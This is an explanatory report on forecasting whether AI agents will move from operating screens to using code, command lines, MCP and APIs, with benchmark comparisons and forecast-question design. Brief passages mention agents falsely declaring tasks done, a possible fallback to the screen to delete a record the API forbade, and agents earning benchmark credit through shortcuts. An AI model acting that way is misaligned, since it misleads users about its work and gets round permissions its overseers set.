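# Forecasting how quickly AI agents will move from operating screens to using code and APIs

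## The ways an AI agent can operate software

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results, until the task is complete or the agent gives up. Much of what people want from agents happens inside other programs, such as calendars, spreadsheets, booking sites and accounting packages, which an agent can operate in two ways. In screen operation, the agent works as a person would, by clicking, typing, dragging and scrolling in the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and menus on a screen. In programmatic operation, it does the task with code, shell commands, direct file edits or calls to an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests by which one program can use another.

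AI agents today operate software both through screens and through code and APIs. Code and APIs could take over most of the work. Screen operation could also become good enough that this shift stalls, because there is little reason to build anything else. Or agents could keep using both, perhaps permanently. To forecast which of these happens, how quickly, and for what share of work, it helps to know what an agent does when it uses each method. A very small task is enough to show most of this.

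### One calendar event, four routes

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison written at Microsoft, uses the example of a request to book a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar at 4 p.m. on March 8.

An agent that works through the screen starts with a screenshot of the open calendar. The model chooses a target, such as the button that creates an event, and returns a click with its horizontal and vertical position in pixels. Software outside the model performs the click and takes a new screenshot. If the form has opened, the model types the title, sets the date and times and presses Save, then uses another screenshot to check that the meeting was added correctly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide for its Claude models, lists 17 such actions, including a zoom for text too small to read. Claude can send several actions at once (click, type,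 screenshot), but developers should halt the batch at the first failure, because a typed title goes into whatever box the previous click selected. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes a step worked without checking.

This route needs a visible interface, a real or virtual display that the agent's software can capture and control, and usually a logged-in account. The calendar's maker doesn't have to do anything to support it.

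On the API route, the agent creates a calendar event by sending one request instead of filling in a form. Google's *Create events* documents a function for this called events.insert. The caller names a calendar ("primary" works for the user's own) and supplies an event, for which only the start and end times are required. Google then returns the finished event. The agent needs a documented function and the user's permission, which the user grants through OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to an account without sharing the password. The user must also have the right to edit that calendar. The caller can choose the event's ID in advance, so that if something breaks just after Google has created the meeting, a second attempt does not produce a duplicate. To avoid a duplicate on the screen route, an agent would have to look at the calendar and notice the first copy.

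A command-line interface (CLI) controls a computer or program by typed text commands. In 2026 a tool called gws put Google's office services behind such commands, and Open Skill Index reproduces the pattern for calendar events. For a user in London, the meeting comes out as a single line:

`gws calendar +insert --summary 'LLM Agent' --start '2027-03-08T16:00:00Z' --end '2027-03-08T17:00:00Z'`

The model writes the command, and the software around it runs the command and passes back the output. OpenAI describes the same loop for its own models. An agent with an unrestricted shell could also write a short script that calls the API directly, which is useful when there are forty meetings to book. But someone has to install gws, set up a Google Cloud project and log in first. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) notes that, according to the project's documentation, Google does not officially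 support it, and quotes a user whose login failed after 45 minutes on the default setup.

The same tool ships with more than 100 "skills", text files that set out its commands for an agent. A skill layer is a packaged set of commands and instructions through which an agent can operate one application. An open shell lets the agent run any code, while a curated skill layer limits it to a fixed list of operations. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and traces most of the failures in its tests of the skill route to gaps and faults in the skills themselves.

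The remaining route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering a program's functions to AI agents as callable tools. An MCP server sits between the service and the AI application and publishes a list of tools that the model can call by name. Google runs one for Calendar. Its *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools, including create_event, which the agent calls with a title, a start time and an end time to book the meeting. A Claude user adds the server by pasting in an address and a set of credentials. The server then becomes a connector, a ready-made link that lets an agent use a service without its screen. Before sensitive actions, such as changing a shared event, Google's server sends the user an approval form if the AI application can display one.

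Even for one calendar, these routes allow different actions. Google's nine MCP tools can find, create, change, respond to and delete events, list calendars and suggest times. None of them can create a new calendar or change who can see one. The command-line tool can do both, according to skills.sh's *gws-calendar* (2026), a directory entry for its calendar skill. A person using the calendar on screen can also do both. An agent with only the MCP tools could book the meeting but could not share the user's calendar with a new colleague.

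### Harnesses and hybrid agents

In every version of the calendar task, software around the model did much of the work, such as taking screenshots, holding credentials or running a command. This software, called the harness, sets what the model sees, which tools it has and how many steps it may take. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research up to August 2026, treats any reported result as the property of a whole configuration of model, harness, environment, and the person or institution that delegated the task. Changing the available commands can change the outcome even when the model stays the same.

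Whoever builds the harness partly decides which route an agent takes, which makes forecasting harder. A model given only a mouse and keyboard will click, however good it is at writing code.

Many harnesses now offer both screen and programmatic operation, and a hybrid agent may use the two within one task. The opening example in Anthropic's guide declares a command shell and a text editor alongside the screen tools. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank's loan-processing agent that checks a credit score through an API, then updates a record in the customer database by clicking through its web pages because the database has no suitable API. UFO, a Windows agent from Microsoft, uses an application's own APIs first and falls back on the screen when none fits.

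Zhu and Cai also recommend that order, provided that the same permissions and record-keeping apply to both routes. Otherwise, an agent that lacks permission to delete a record through the API might fall back to the screen and delete it by clicking.

Some methods look like code or API use but still operate the screen. OpenAI lets a model operate a screen by writing programs that use code libraries to move the mouse or drive a web browser, and recommends this method over individual clicks for its GPT-6 Astra model. This is still screen operation under the definitions above, because the task goes through the graphical interface. A vendor can also wrap a sequence of menus in a function, so that an agent calls something like GenerateReport with two dates while hidden software clicks through the dialog boxes. Strictly, that is screen operation too, although only a function call would appear in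 the agent's log. Measuring the shift by counting lines of code or function calls would misclassify both cases.

### What each route gives up

The Microsoft comparison covers nine dimensions. The four most directly relevant to how quickly agents might move from operating screens to using code and APIs are reach, speed, reliability and what the user can see.

A screen agent can try almost any software with a visible interface, while an API agent can use only the functions that developers have chosen to publish. Zhang and colleagues single out phone apps, whose makers often restrict outside access to protect their own platforms. An API agent is generally faster, because one call replaces a series of clicks, each of which requires some work from the model.

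The API is also more reliable, for two reasons. First, published functions come in versions and change with notice, whereas a redesigned page or a pop-up window can disrupt an agent that works from pictures. Second, the API usually needs fewer steps, which matters because errors compound. Suppose each screen step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. A twenty-step task then succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this calculation understates their success rate, but it shows why reducing the number of steps matters so much.

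Whether an agent's actions are easier to see on the screen route or through an API depends on who is checking, and when. Microsoft's researchers credit the screen route with transparency, because a user can watch each click and step in, while API calls happen out of sight. Zhu and Cai call APIs the most legible interface an agent can have, because the service can identify the caller, check the request and keep a record. Someone sitting at the computer sees more on the screen route, but an auditor who arrives a week later probably learns more from the API's records.

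All of this is inferred from how the two designs work, and the Microsoft paper reports no experiment of its own. At least one of its judgements already looks doubtful. It says drawing and design tasks are best done by direct visual interaction, but Zhou and colleagues found command-based agents competitive on such tasks, apparently because a diagram's shapes and labels are stored as structured data that a command can edit.

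The paper recommends using APIs where they are stable and well documented, the screen where no API exists or where someone needs to check what a page looks like, and both where an API covers only part of the job. As new APIs appear, the owner of a combined agent can switch steps from clicking to API calls without rebuilding the whole system. If most developers followed this advice, the speed of the shift would depend largely on how fast software makers publish usable APIs, and less on how capable the models become. The paper predicts that agents will use a mixture of the two methods, and that both will improve as coding assistants make APIs cheaper to build and better vision models make screens easier to handle.

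Sager, Meyer and colleagues recommend in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (March 2026) that general-purpose agents rely on mouse, touch and keyboard rather than APIs. They argue that screens follow widely shared conventions, while the structured text underneath is often missing or inconsistent. They regard most purpose-built commands, such as create_event, as shortcuts that help on narrow tests and that someone has to build by hand.

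The objection that interfaces for agents must be built by hand has weakened since the survey by Sager and colleagues, which covered papers from 2018 to 2024. gws now generates its commands automatically from Google's machine-readable description of its APIs, so a new function becomes available without a new release. This works only because Google publishes such a description. The objection still holds for software without an API, such as an old payroll program.

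### A short history

Software that clicks through other software is older than language models. Companies used it for testing and repetitive office work, and *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) describes how people had to repair its fixed scripts by hand whenever a layout changed. The first language-model agents mostly worked without screens. ReAct (2022) had a model alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the result, and Toolformer (2023) trained one to decide when to call an API. Screen operation lagged partly because models could not reliably identify where to click. When Anthropic released computer use for Claude in October 2024, the developer Simon Willison said the main advance was that the model could give the coordinates of a point in a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do. OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator,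 in January 2025 and warned that the underlying model was not yet reliable enough to automate whole operating systems.

In 2025, attention shifted to the command line. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI let models read and edit files and run programs in a terminal, and MCP, which Anthropic had introduced in late 2024, gave agents a common way to connect to other services. Products in 2026 developed both screen control and access through code and APIs. Google's services gained a command-line tool and official MCP servers, and a July revision of MCP tightened its rules on authorization. Anthropic released a new set of screen tools dated August 2026, and OpenAI recommended code as a way to control the screen.

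Software development went programmatic early, partly because its raw material is text in files and programmers already worked by typed command. Zhu and Cai add that tests give a partial check on whether a change works, and that version control shows exactly what the agent altered and usually lets someone undo it. Few other kinds of office work have all of these advantages. Sager and colleagues leave coding agents out of their survey of computer use, and forecasters also have good reason to count them separately. A figure that combines coding with other work could show a large programmatic share before anything had changed for an accountant or a receptionist. It is still an open question how quickly agents will move to code and APIs for the expense forms, slide decks, customer records and booking systems that people still operate mainly by screen. The APIs for that software may cover all of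 a job, part of it or none.

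## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

"Agents will shift from screens to APIs" is too vague to forecast. Two people could look at the same year's products and disagree about whether the shift had happened. A forecast can be scored only if it has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event happened.

Two assessments from 2026 differ sharply on whether AI computer use is solved. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cited a best completion rate of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks. In September, Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, judged the problem mostly solved after trying newly released models from Anthropic and OpenAI on simple jobs, most of which came up while he was writing the article. The newer models may explain part of the gap. But the assessments use different tests and neither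 gives a threshold for "solved", so both could be right.

### Four questions in one

People who talk about a shift to APIs may mean that agents succeed more often with code and APIs, that agents choose them when the screen is also an option, that products offer them, or that most real work is done through them. Some of these can be true while others are false. A payroll clerk's agent might succeed more often through APIs and choose them whenever it can, but still do most of its work by clicking because the payroll program has no API.

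The table gives one workable version of each question. The thresholds are illustrative, and a forecaster could reasonably pick others.

| Subject | Unit | Denominator | Resolves YES if | Date | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Task passed | All tasks in a set that both routes attempt | The best programmatic agent passes at least 10 percentage points more tasks than the best screen agent | 31 December 2027 | One benchmark with the same starting state and checker for both |
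| Choice | Task attempted | Tasks that either route could finish, given to an agent that has both | Programmatic operation makes every change in more than half | 30 June 2027 | Published action logs |
| Products | Product | Ten office agents, listed by name when the question opens | At least seven try an API or connector before the screen by default | 31 December 2027 | The makers' documentation |
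| Real work | Completed task, weighted by the hours a person would need | All agent tasks outside software development | Programmatic operation alone completes more than half of the weighted total | 31 December 2028 | A provider's usage report; void if no provider publishes one |

The choice of tasks can settle the success question in advance. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks it calls the CLI-Advantage Suite, and all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents. The result is fair for those tasks, but a question about phone use in general should not be based on it.

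Rules about how agents may be prepared are just as important. In the 440-task comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the best screen agent passed 59.1% of tasks and the best skill-based agent passed 48.2%. The researchers then used the test's own checker to find and repair gaps in the skills, which raised the skill-based agent's pass rate to 69.3%. They present this as a diagnostic upper bound, but unless the question excludes such repairs, it could resolve either way on the same paper. The question should also count a task as failed when an agent gives up because no suitable command exists, since leaving those tasks out would hide the main weakness of skill-based agents.

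Benchmarks also become outdated. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, which leaves little room for one route to outscore the other. A question should therefore name the exact release of the benchmark and specify a replacement in case its maintainers stop running it.

Settling the choice question requires an agent that can use both routes and a record of each action. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a promising source, WeaveBench, whose automated judge inspects action traces and logs as well as the finished files. However, its 114 tasks are designed to combine screen, command-line, code and browser work, so a finding that agents mix the two routes would be almost guaranteed. Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, could bias the result away from screen use, because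 only 34% of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool.

The hardest part of the product question is defining "offer". Microsoft's release plan for Copilot Studio, its software for building agents, lists the public preview of computer use for May 2025 and general availability for May 2026. Whether Microsoft offered computer use by the end of 2025 therefore depends on whether a preview counts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offered screen operation by July 2026, according to the newsletter Department of Product, so asking whether the big AI companies offer it no longer helps. It is more informative to ask whether their products try the screen or code and APIs first.

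Real work is probably what most people care about, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. The companies that run the agents own the logs, and any one company's customers may be unusual. The table weights tasks by hours because counting them equally would mislead. The median task takes a person about two minutes in the original OSWorld and about 1.6 hours in its successor, so an unweighted count would give changing a setting the same importance as most of a morning's work.

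All four questions, as written, measure a level on one date, so they can't show a shift. If programmatic operation handles 55% of tasks in December 2027, that share could be rising toward 90% or could have been at 55% for two years. To tell whether code and APIs are replacing screen operation or the mix is stable, a forecaster has to ask the same question at two dates, with the same tasks and counting rules. Each measurement should use the newest models at that date, since the forecast includes their improvement.

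### One log, three answers

"Programmatic share" can mean the fraction of actions, effort or completed tasks done by programmatic operation, and these fractions can be very different. Suppose an agent has to update ten price lists for an online shop, with 50 prices on each. It updates four lists on screen, using one action per price. It updates another five by writing and running one script for each. For the last list, it exports the file, edits it with a script and loads it back, using five clicks in total for the export and reload. Each screen action uses 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and each script uses 4,000.

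| Lists | Screen actions | Scripts run | Screen tokens | Script tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four on screen | 200 | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Five by script | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20,000 |
| One by both | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | **205** | **6** | **41,000** | **24,000** |

Programmatic work accounts for about 3% of actions (6 of 211), 37% of tokens (24,000 of 65,000), and 50% of completed tasks, or 60% if the mixed list counts as programmatic. All of these figures are correct, and a headline could use any of them.

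Counting by action is especially misleading, because one script replaces fifty clicks. The agent would have to script 50 lists for every one it did on screen before scripts made up even half of all actions. A question with the threshold "most actions" would resolve NO even if code handled 97% of the lists.

Published figures have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its "budget" on code, API or file operations, but when the paper counts actions across models, clicks slightly outnumber terminal commands. Even "step" is ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, it averaged 482 tool calls per task but only 103 steps.

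When some attempts fail, the question about choice and the question about real work can have different answers. Suppose the agent also tried to script five more lists and every script failed. It would have chosen code alone for ten of fifteen lists (67%), but code alone would account for only five of the ten completed lists (50%). An analyst who used only completed tasks to study choice would miss every case in which an agent chose code and failed.

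### Rulings for borderline cases

When an action looks like one route but works like the other, a sensible test is what receives the step that changes something. The action is screen operation if that step goes to a visible control, such as a button or a text box, and programmatic if it goes to a program's functions, files or stored data.

| Case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Python code that only moves the mouse or presses keys | Screen | The program receives ordinary clicks and typing |
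| An MCP call that only clicks | Screen | The call is just a way of delivering the click |
| Browser automation through page elements, such as finding "Save" in the page's code and pressing it | Screen, with a separate tally | The page's own controls still do the task |
| Reading the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen made for assistive software | Neither | Reading changes nothing; classify the action that follows |
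| Running JavaScript in a page | Programmatic, unless the script only presses the page's controls | The script can call the site's functions or change its data directly |
| Typing commands into a terminal, macro editor or developer console opened on screen | Programmatic for the commands, screen for opening the window | The typed command does the work |
| Clicking once to export a file, then editing it by script | Mixed as a task; one screen action, then programmatic actions | Both routes were necessary |

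Agents often use code to control the mouse. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the Claude models used Anthropic's screen tool, and all the other models wrote Python with pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. Agents can also operate a screen through MCP. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) sends clicks, drags and typing through an MCP server inside a virtual machine, and has a separate route for shell commands.

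The accessibility ruling follows existing practice. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes agents on the original OSWorld as acting only through the graphical interface, even when they receive an accessibility tree with each screenshot.

Zhou and colleagues barred their screen agents from opening a terminal, developer console or macro editor, even by clicking on it. They also barred their command-line agents from editing files directly, because they wanted to test the skills. A forecaster shouldn't copy that second rule, since a direct file edit is clearly programmatic and agents outside a laboratory are free to make one.

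How the question classifies terminal commands could change the total substantially. These commands made up about a quarter of the actions XLANG Lab's agents took. The agents had screen tools, so they presumably typed many of the commands into a window on the screen. Counting by tool would classify all of those as screen operation.

The ruling most open to dispute is whether browser automation counts as operating a screen or as using code. Achiya Cohen writes in *How to Connect Your AI Coding Agent to a Browser on macOS* (2026) that the usual fix is to give a coding agent a "headless" browser, which has no visible window, and control it with code libraries such as Playwright or Puppeteer. This setup may have no screen in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes its screen-operating model as working without "OS-or web-specific APIs", but that phrase doesn't clearly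 settle how to classify browser automation.

The argument for calling it screen operation is that the agent still depends on the page made for people. It needs no API from the site's owner, it can do only what the page allows, and a redesign may break it. Those features matter when forecasting whether software makers will open a separate route for agents. Someone forecasting demand for better vision models could reasonably classify it differently, so the table includes a separate tally.

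The question needs to specify that JavaScript will be classified by what the script does. A script that presses "Save" is browser automation, while one that rewrites the data behind the page bypasses the interface. XLANG Lab's auditors looked for this second kind of shortcut, through browser storage and APIs, when they checked whether agents could earn credit without doing the task.

OpenAI presents mixing screen use with code, such as exporting a file and then editing it with a script, as a selling point. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes a passage in which the agent opens a page, downloads a file, changes it with a terminal command and views the result in the browser. If the forecast question counted such a task as either screen use or code use, it would leave out one of the three possible outcomes, that agents keep mixing the two.

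### How earlier questions turned out

People have already bet on questions like these at Manifold, a prediction-market site where traders mostly use play money. In January 2024 a user opened *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024), a market on whether an AI could navigate any graphical interface about as well as a person. To settle it, the creator would put on a blindfold and, using only voice commands, direct an agent to log in to Manifold and resolve the market as YES within 30 minutes.

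The market resolved NO in January 2025. Its creator had tried Anthropic's computer-use demo on a Manifold market, but the demo crashed after hitting rate limits. The bigger obstacle was that the creator knew of no ready-made agent with both a voice interface and control of a computer. Traders suggested ways to connect the two, and the creator ruled out any that needed custom code, while admitting that this reading of the criteria was rather ad hoc. The creator also regretted making voice so central.

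The question had started out being about clicking, but its answer now also depended on voice products, so the price had to reflect both. If a trader gave an 80% chance that an agent could handle the clicking and an independent 40% chance that a suitable voice product would exist, the right price for YES was 32%. Anyone who read that price as a forecast about clicking alone would have badly underestimated the trader's confidence in the agent.

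The same user ran a better-designed companion question, Manifold's *What GUI tasks will Claude be able to do automatically before end of 2024?*, which judged each task separately and required four successes in five attempts for YES. Claude passed the tests for sending an email, listing open browser tabs and exiting vim, a text editor that runs in a terminal. It failed four others. It had no way to drag a file between folders, refused to transfer money between bank accounts, and hit request limits on the remaining two. Under the rulings above, the vim task should not have been on the list, because a typed command was enough to complete it. A trader pointed this out before the test.

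Manifold's *Will a frontier AI lab release a computer-use agent product by April?* had a deadline of 1 April 2025. The agent had to click buttons in a graphical interface, so one that used only the command line or APIs did not count. It also had to be a consumer product from the lab itself, broadly usable, out of beta, and open to all users "at least in some regions and on some payment plans". A copy from January 2025 shows separate prices for Microsoft (64%), OpenAI (49%), Google (45%), Anthropic (43%) and xAI (16%).

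That copy predates the deadline and carries no official result. The criteria can still be applied to what happened next, but the result depends on how strictly they are read. On 23 January, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser, as a "research preview" for Pro users in the United States. The Pro plan cost $200 a month, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. Everyone on one payment plan in one country could use the agent, which fits the clause about access. But a research preview sounds a lot like a beta, which the same sentence of the criteria excluded. The stricter reading is probably better, since "not in beta" would exclude little if it allowed a research preview.

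OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced the successor's release to Pro, Plus and Team users in July 2025, too late to help. That product could run terminal commands as well as browse, but it would still have passed the rule about graphical interfaces, which excluded only agents that never used one. So this market could show that screen agents had arrived, but not whether they did most of their work by clicking.

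Broad wording caused a different problem in Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, which had an end-of-2025 deadline. Its creator planned to collect counterexamples and judge them personally, and the question resolved NO. Because the title includes "all", one convincing failure is enough for a NO, so readers can learn little from the outcome about how many tasks the models could do.

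Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* was much clearer. It named AI Digest as its source, specified which bracket would win if the score fell exactly on a boundary, and resolved to 70–80%. Its wording is a good model, but it accepted scores from "any method". Although OSWorld is widely associated with clicking, an agent that wrote scripts could have set the record, and the market would have resolved the same way.

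### Turning a disagreement into two questions

The person who started a 2026 online discussion wrote that the command line had become the dominant form of AI. They had not predicted this but thought it obvious in hindsight, because language models are strongest with text. One commenter doubted that the command line would still be dominant a year later. The commenter thought models would become good enough to use the software that already exists for everyone else, but wasn't sure how to make that prediction testable. Another expected people to get better user interfaces while the models kept using the command line underneath.

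Part of the difficulty is that "dominant" can refer to what a person uses to give an agent work or to what the agent uses to do it. The commenters could easily agree on the first of these, so each needs its own question:

> **What people use**
> On 31 December 2027, will at least three of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI direct new users of their main general-purpose agent to a graphical app or web page, rather than a terminal, on the agent's official getting-started page? If a page lists both, the first counts.

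> **What agents use.** This question concerns the agent with the highest score published by 31 December 2027 on the June 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0, among agents with both screen and programmatic tools and public action logs. Does it make every change by programmatic operation in more than half of all 108 tasks, every change by screen operation in more than half, or neither? Two people classify each task under the rulings above, and a third decides where they disagree. The question is void if no agent qualifies.

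The question about agents counts attempted tasks because it concerns whether agents choose screens or code and APIs. Counting only completed tasks would also leave a small sample, since the best agent in the original tests finished only about 22 of the 108. The question has three possible answers so that a lasting mixture of the two approaches can be one of them.

Both commenters could put a high probability on YES for the question about what people use. The sceptic should expect agents to operate screens and the other commenter should expect them to work programmatically, so they could now bet against each other on the question about what agents use. Whoever settles the bet should also record shell commands separately from API and MCP calls. If agents moved from the command line to connectors, the sceptic would be right that the CLI had been replaced but wrong about what replaced it.

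## Testing which route succeeds more often on the same tasks

An agent's pass rate depends partly on whether it uses the screen or code, but also on how hard the tasks are, how strictly they are graded and which model runs the agent. To isolate the effect of the route, researchers have to hold the other factors fixed. The screen agent and the code agent need the same goal, in wording that favours neither route, and the same starting state, including open files and settings. The same model should run both agents. Researchers also have to grade both with the same final check, which should use only the result, such as the saved spreadsheet.

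The last condition is easy to neglect. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, the phone test where every command-line agent beat every screen agent, the best command-line agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.9% of the tasks. The screen agents ran open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and none passed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps. The researchers suspect that an agent seeing one screenshot at a time loses track of what it saw in the previous app. They may be right, but a weaker model would also do badly at such tasks, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

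Comparing the two routes means comparing agents that take different actions, but the interfaces can also differ in what they allow an agent to do at all. For example, a calendar's screen might let an agent share the calendar while its MCP tools do not. Several of the results below depend heavily on whether the researchers removed this difference in capability.

### Screen against command line on 440 desktop tasks

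Zhou and colleagues used the same goal, starting state and final check for both routes on each of 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including LibreOffice, the sound editor Audacity and Chrome. They started from tasks that Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had written for *OpenComputer*, a benchmark of desktop work, and kept the applications for which the open-source project CLI-Anything already supplied command-line skills. The original instructions often specified which menus to open, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the outcome. They also removed tasks that made sense on only one route and added others to restore the balance.

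In one task, the agent starts with an empty project open in Audacity and has to create three tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order from the top, and save the project. A screen agent receives screenshots and may only click, drag, type, scroll and press keys. A command-line agent may use the shell to find skills, run them and inspect files, but it has to make every change through a skill or a command that the skill recommends. If no skill can do the job, the agent has to declare the task infeasible and fails the task.

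The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. The screen agent used the older model, so the 10.9-point gap reflects a difference in model as well as route. Three models ran on both routes, and their results differed much more between the two.

| Model | Screen | Command line with original skills | Screen lead (points) |
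|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 23.9 |

When both routes use the same model, the screen's lead is two to three times as large as the headline figure. GPT-5.5 might have widened that lead, but the researchers did not test it on the screen.

The command-line results also vary far more by type of work than the screen results. GPT-5.5 passed all 19 tasks in the game engine Godot but only 4 of 41 in RenderDoc, a program for debugging graphics, while GPT-5.4's pass rate on the screen stayed between 43% and 88% in every category. Screen agents did better with audio, presentations, video calls and web browsing, where a user can follow the visible controls through the job. Command-line agents did as well or better where a file stores the result as structured data. For example, one task was to make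 a four-page diagram of a software system, with named boxes and connecting arrows. The command-line agents created the pages and boxes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

The researchers read 80 failed attempts by the best agent on each route. They traced 75 of the 80 command-line failures to the skills, which either lacked the necessary operation or did not work as documented. In one case, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file, but the skill could read only its own file format and crashed on a real FreeCAD document. Other failures were subtler. FreeCAD's screen automatically gives a new sphere the internal name "Sphere". An agent working by command gave its sphere the internal name "Planet", which the task had specified only as the visible label, so the check could not find the object.

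Of the 80 failures on the screen, 49 came from carrying out the procedure wrongly, such as doing steps in the wrong order or stopping early, and 31 came from not finding the right menu or control. One agent created three audio labels correctly, clicked through an export dialog and declared the task done, but the exported file did not exist. Screen attempts also took longer. The best screen agent averaged 456 seconds, compared with 188 for the best command-line agent.

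### What the repaired skills show

If faulty skills caused most of the command-line failures, better skills should remove them. To test this, the researchers had Codex list every property that the graders' code could check, such as a track's name or a slide's background. The original skills could reliably produce the right result for 37.6% of these checks. Codex then repaired or extended the skills until they passed every check, and GPT-5.5 tried the 440 tasks again. Its pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, about ten points above the best screen agent's.

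An agent whose skills covered 37.6% of the checks had already passed 48.2% of the tasks. The second figure can be higher because the two percentages have different denominators. Some checks matter to many more tasks than others, and a skill that handles a check only in narrow circumstances counts as a failure in the first figure but may be good enough for a particular task.

The 69.3% is an upper bound, because Codex had information about exactly which properties of which files the test would inspect, while people who write skills for the public have to guess what users will want. The researchers don't claim that the repaired skills would work as well on new tasks. The result shows that the missing operations could be added and that adding them can reverse the ranking, but not how often anyone will add them without knowing what will be tested.

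Even with every check covered, GPT-5.5 failed 135 of the 440 tasks. It still passed only 6 of the 17 web tasks, while the screen agent had passed 15. It passed two fewer spreadsheet tasks and three fewer document tasks than before, changes small enough to be chance. Evidently, an agent that has a suitable command can still fail to choose it or to combine it with others correctly. The original results also support this, since GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with identical skills in Codex. The finding that skills caused 94% of failures comes only from GPT-5.5's attempts. For the other three command-line agents, the model's own weaknesses must have caused much of the shortfall.

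The researchers also tried to help the screen agent by adding step-by-step directions to 176 tasks. With them, GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster but passed only one more task, 106 instead of 105. Finding the right menu was apparently not the main obstacle. But adding directions was a much smaller change than rebuilding the other agent's tools, so comparing the two improvements doesn't show how much each route could still improve.

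### Could the 10.9-point gap be chance?

A different set of 440 tasks would have produced somewhat different pass rates. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.591 × 0.409 / 440 + 0.482 × 0.518 / 440) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way, so the screen agent's lead plausibly lies between about 4 and 17 points.

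Both agents attempted the same tasks, so their results were not independent, and the correct margin of error depends on how many tasks exactly one of them passed. The screen agent passed 260 tasks and the command-line agent 212. If the screen agent had passed every task the command-line agent did plus 48 more, the margin would be 2.9 points. If the two had passed as few of the same tasks as those totals allow, it would be 8.9 points. The screen agent's lead exceeds even the larger margin, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it.

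The calculation above describes what might happen with more tasks in these 18 applications. Forecasts for other software are much more uncertain, because tasks in one application tend to succeed or fail together when they rely on the same skills. RenderDoc alone accounts for 17 of the 48 tasks that separate the two agents, and without it the lead shrinks to about 8 points.

### Letting the agent write its own code

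The ban on scripting matters more for the forecast than the sampling error does. An agent that finds no skill for changing a spreadsheet can usually write a few lines of Python to do it, and in most offices nobody would stop it. Zhou and colleagues banned scripting to test the skills, and they say their results should not be read as a limit on what agents with unrestricted tools can do.

Wei and colleagues ran a comparison without the ban on scripts. They kept 14 of OpenComputer's 33 applications, those whose tasks an agent could reasonably do from a terminal, which left 343 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 67.2% of them working in Claude Code with skills, shell commands and Python, and 73.0% working on the screen. The screen's lead was 5.8 points, compared with 23.9 for the same model in the test that banned scripts. The margin of error, calculated as before, is about 6.8 points, so the two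 routes could be equally successful.

Lifting the ban probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, but not all of it. The researchers had already excluded software that is poorly suited to terminals. OpenComputer's menu-by-menu instructions, the kind that Zhou and colleagues later rewrote, may instead have helped the screen agent. The two experiments are also not fully independent evidence, because the teams overlap and one test borrowed its tasks from the other.

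### Business software through a browser, a list of tools or a terminal

Most clerical work now happens in web applications that have APIs. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three of these applications: ServiceNow, which companies use for IT support and internal requests (330 tasks), the software-development site GitLab (192), and ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and orders (207). The researchers work at ServiceNow. They took the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks designed for web agents, which should make it less likely that they picked tasks to suit a terminal.

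They built three types of agent and ran each with the same four models. The tool-use agent could call only the functions on an existing MCP server (83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext). The web agent operated the site in a browser, mostly by reading a text description of the page and choosing elements to click or fill in. The earlier rulings class this kind of browser automation as screen operation but tally it separately. The web agent could also run JavaScript, so some of its actions may have been programmatic. The terminal agent had a command line, file storage, and permission to send requests to the product's API. In the main test it received no documentation and had to work out the API from memory and by trial and error.

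The table gives the share of all 729 tasks that each agent passed, with the average cost of the model per task.

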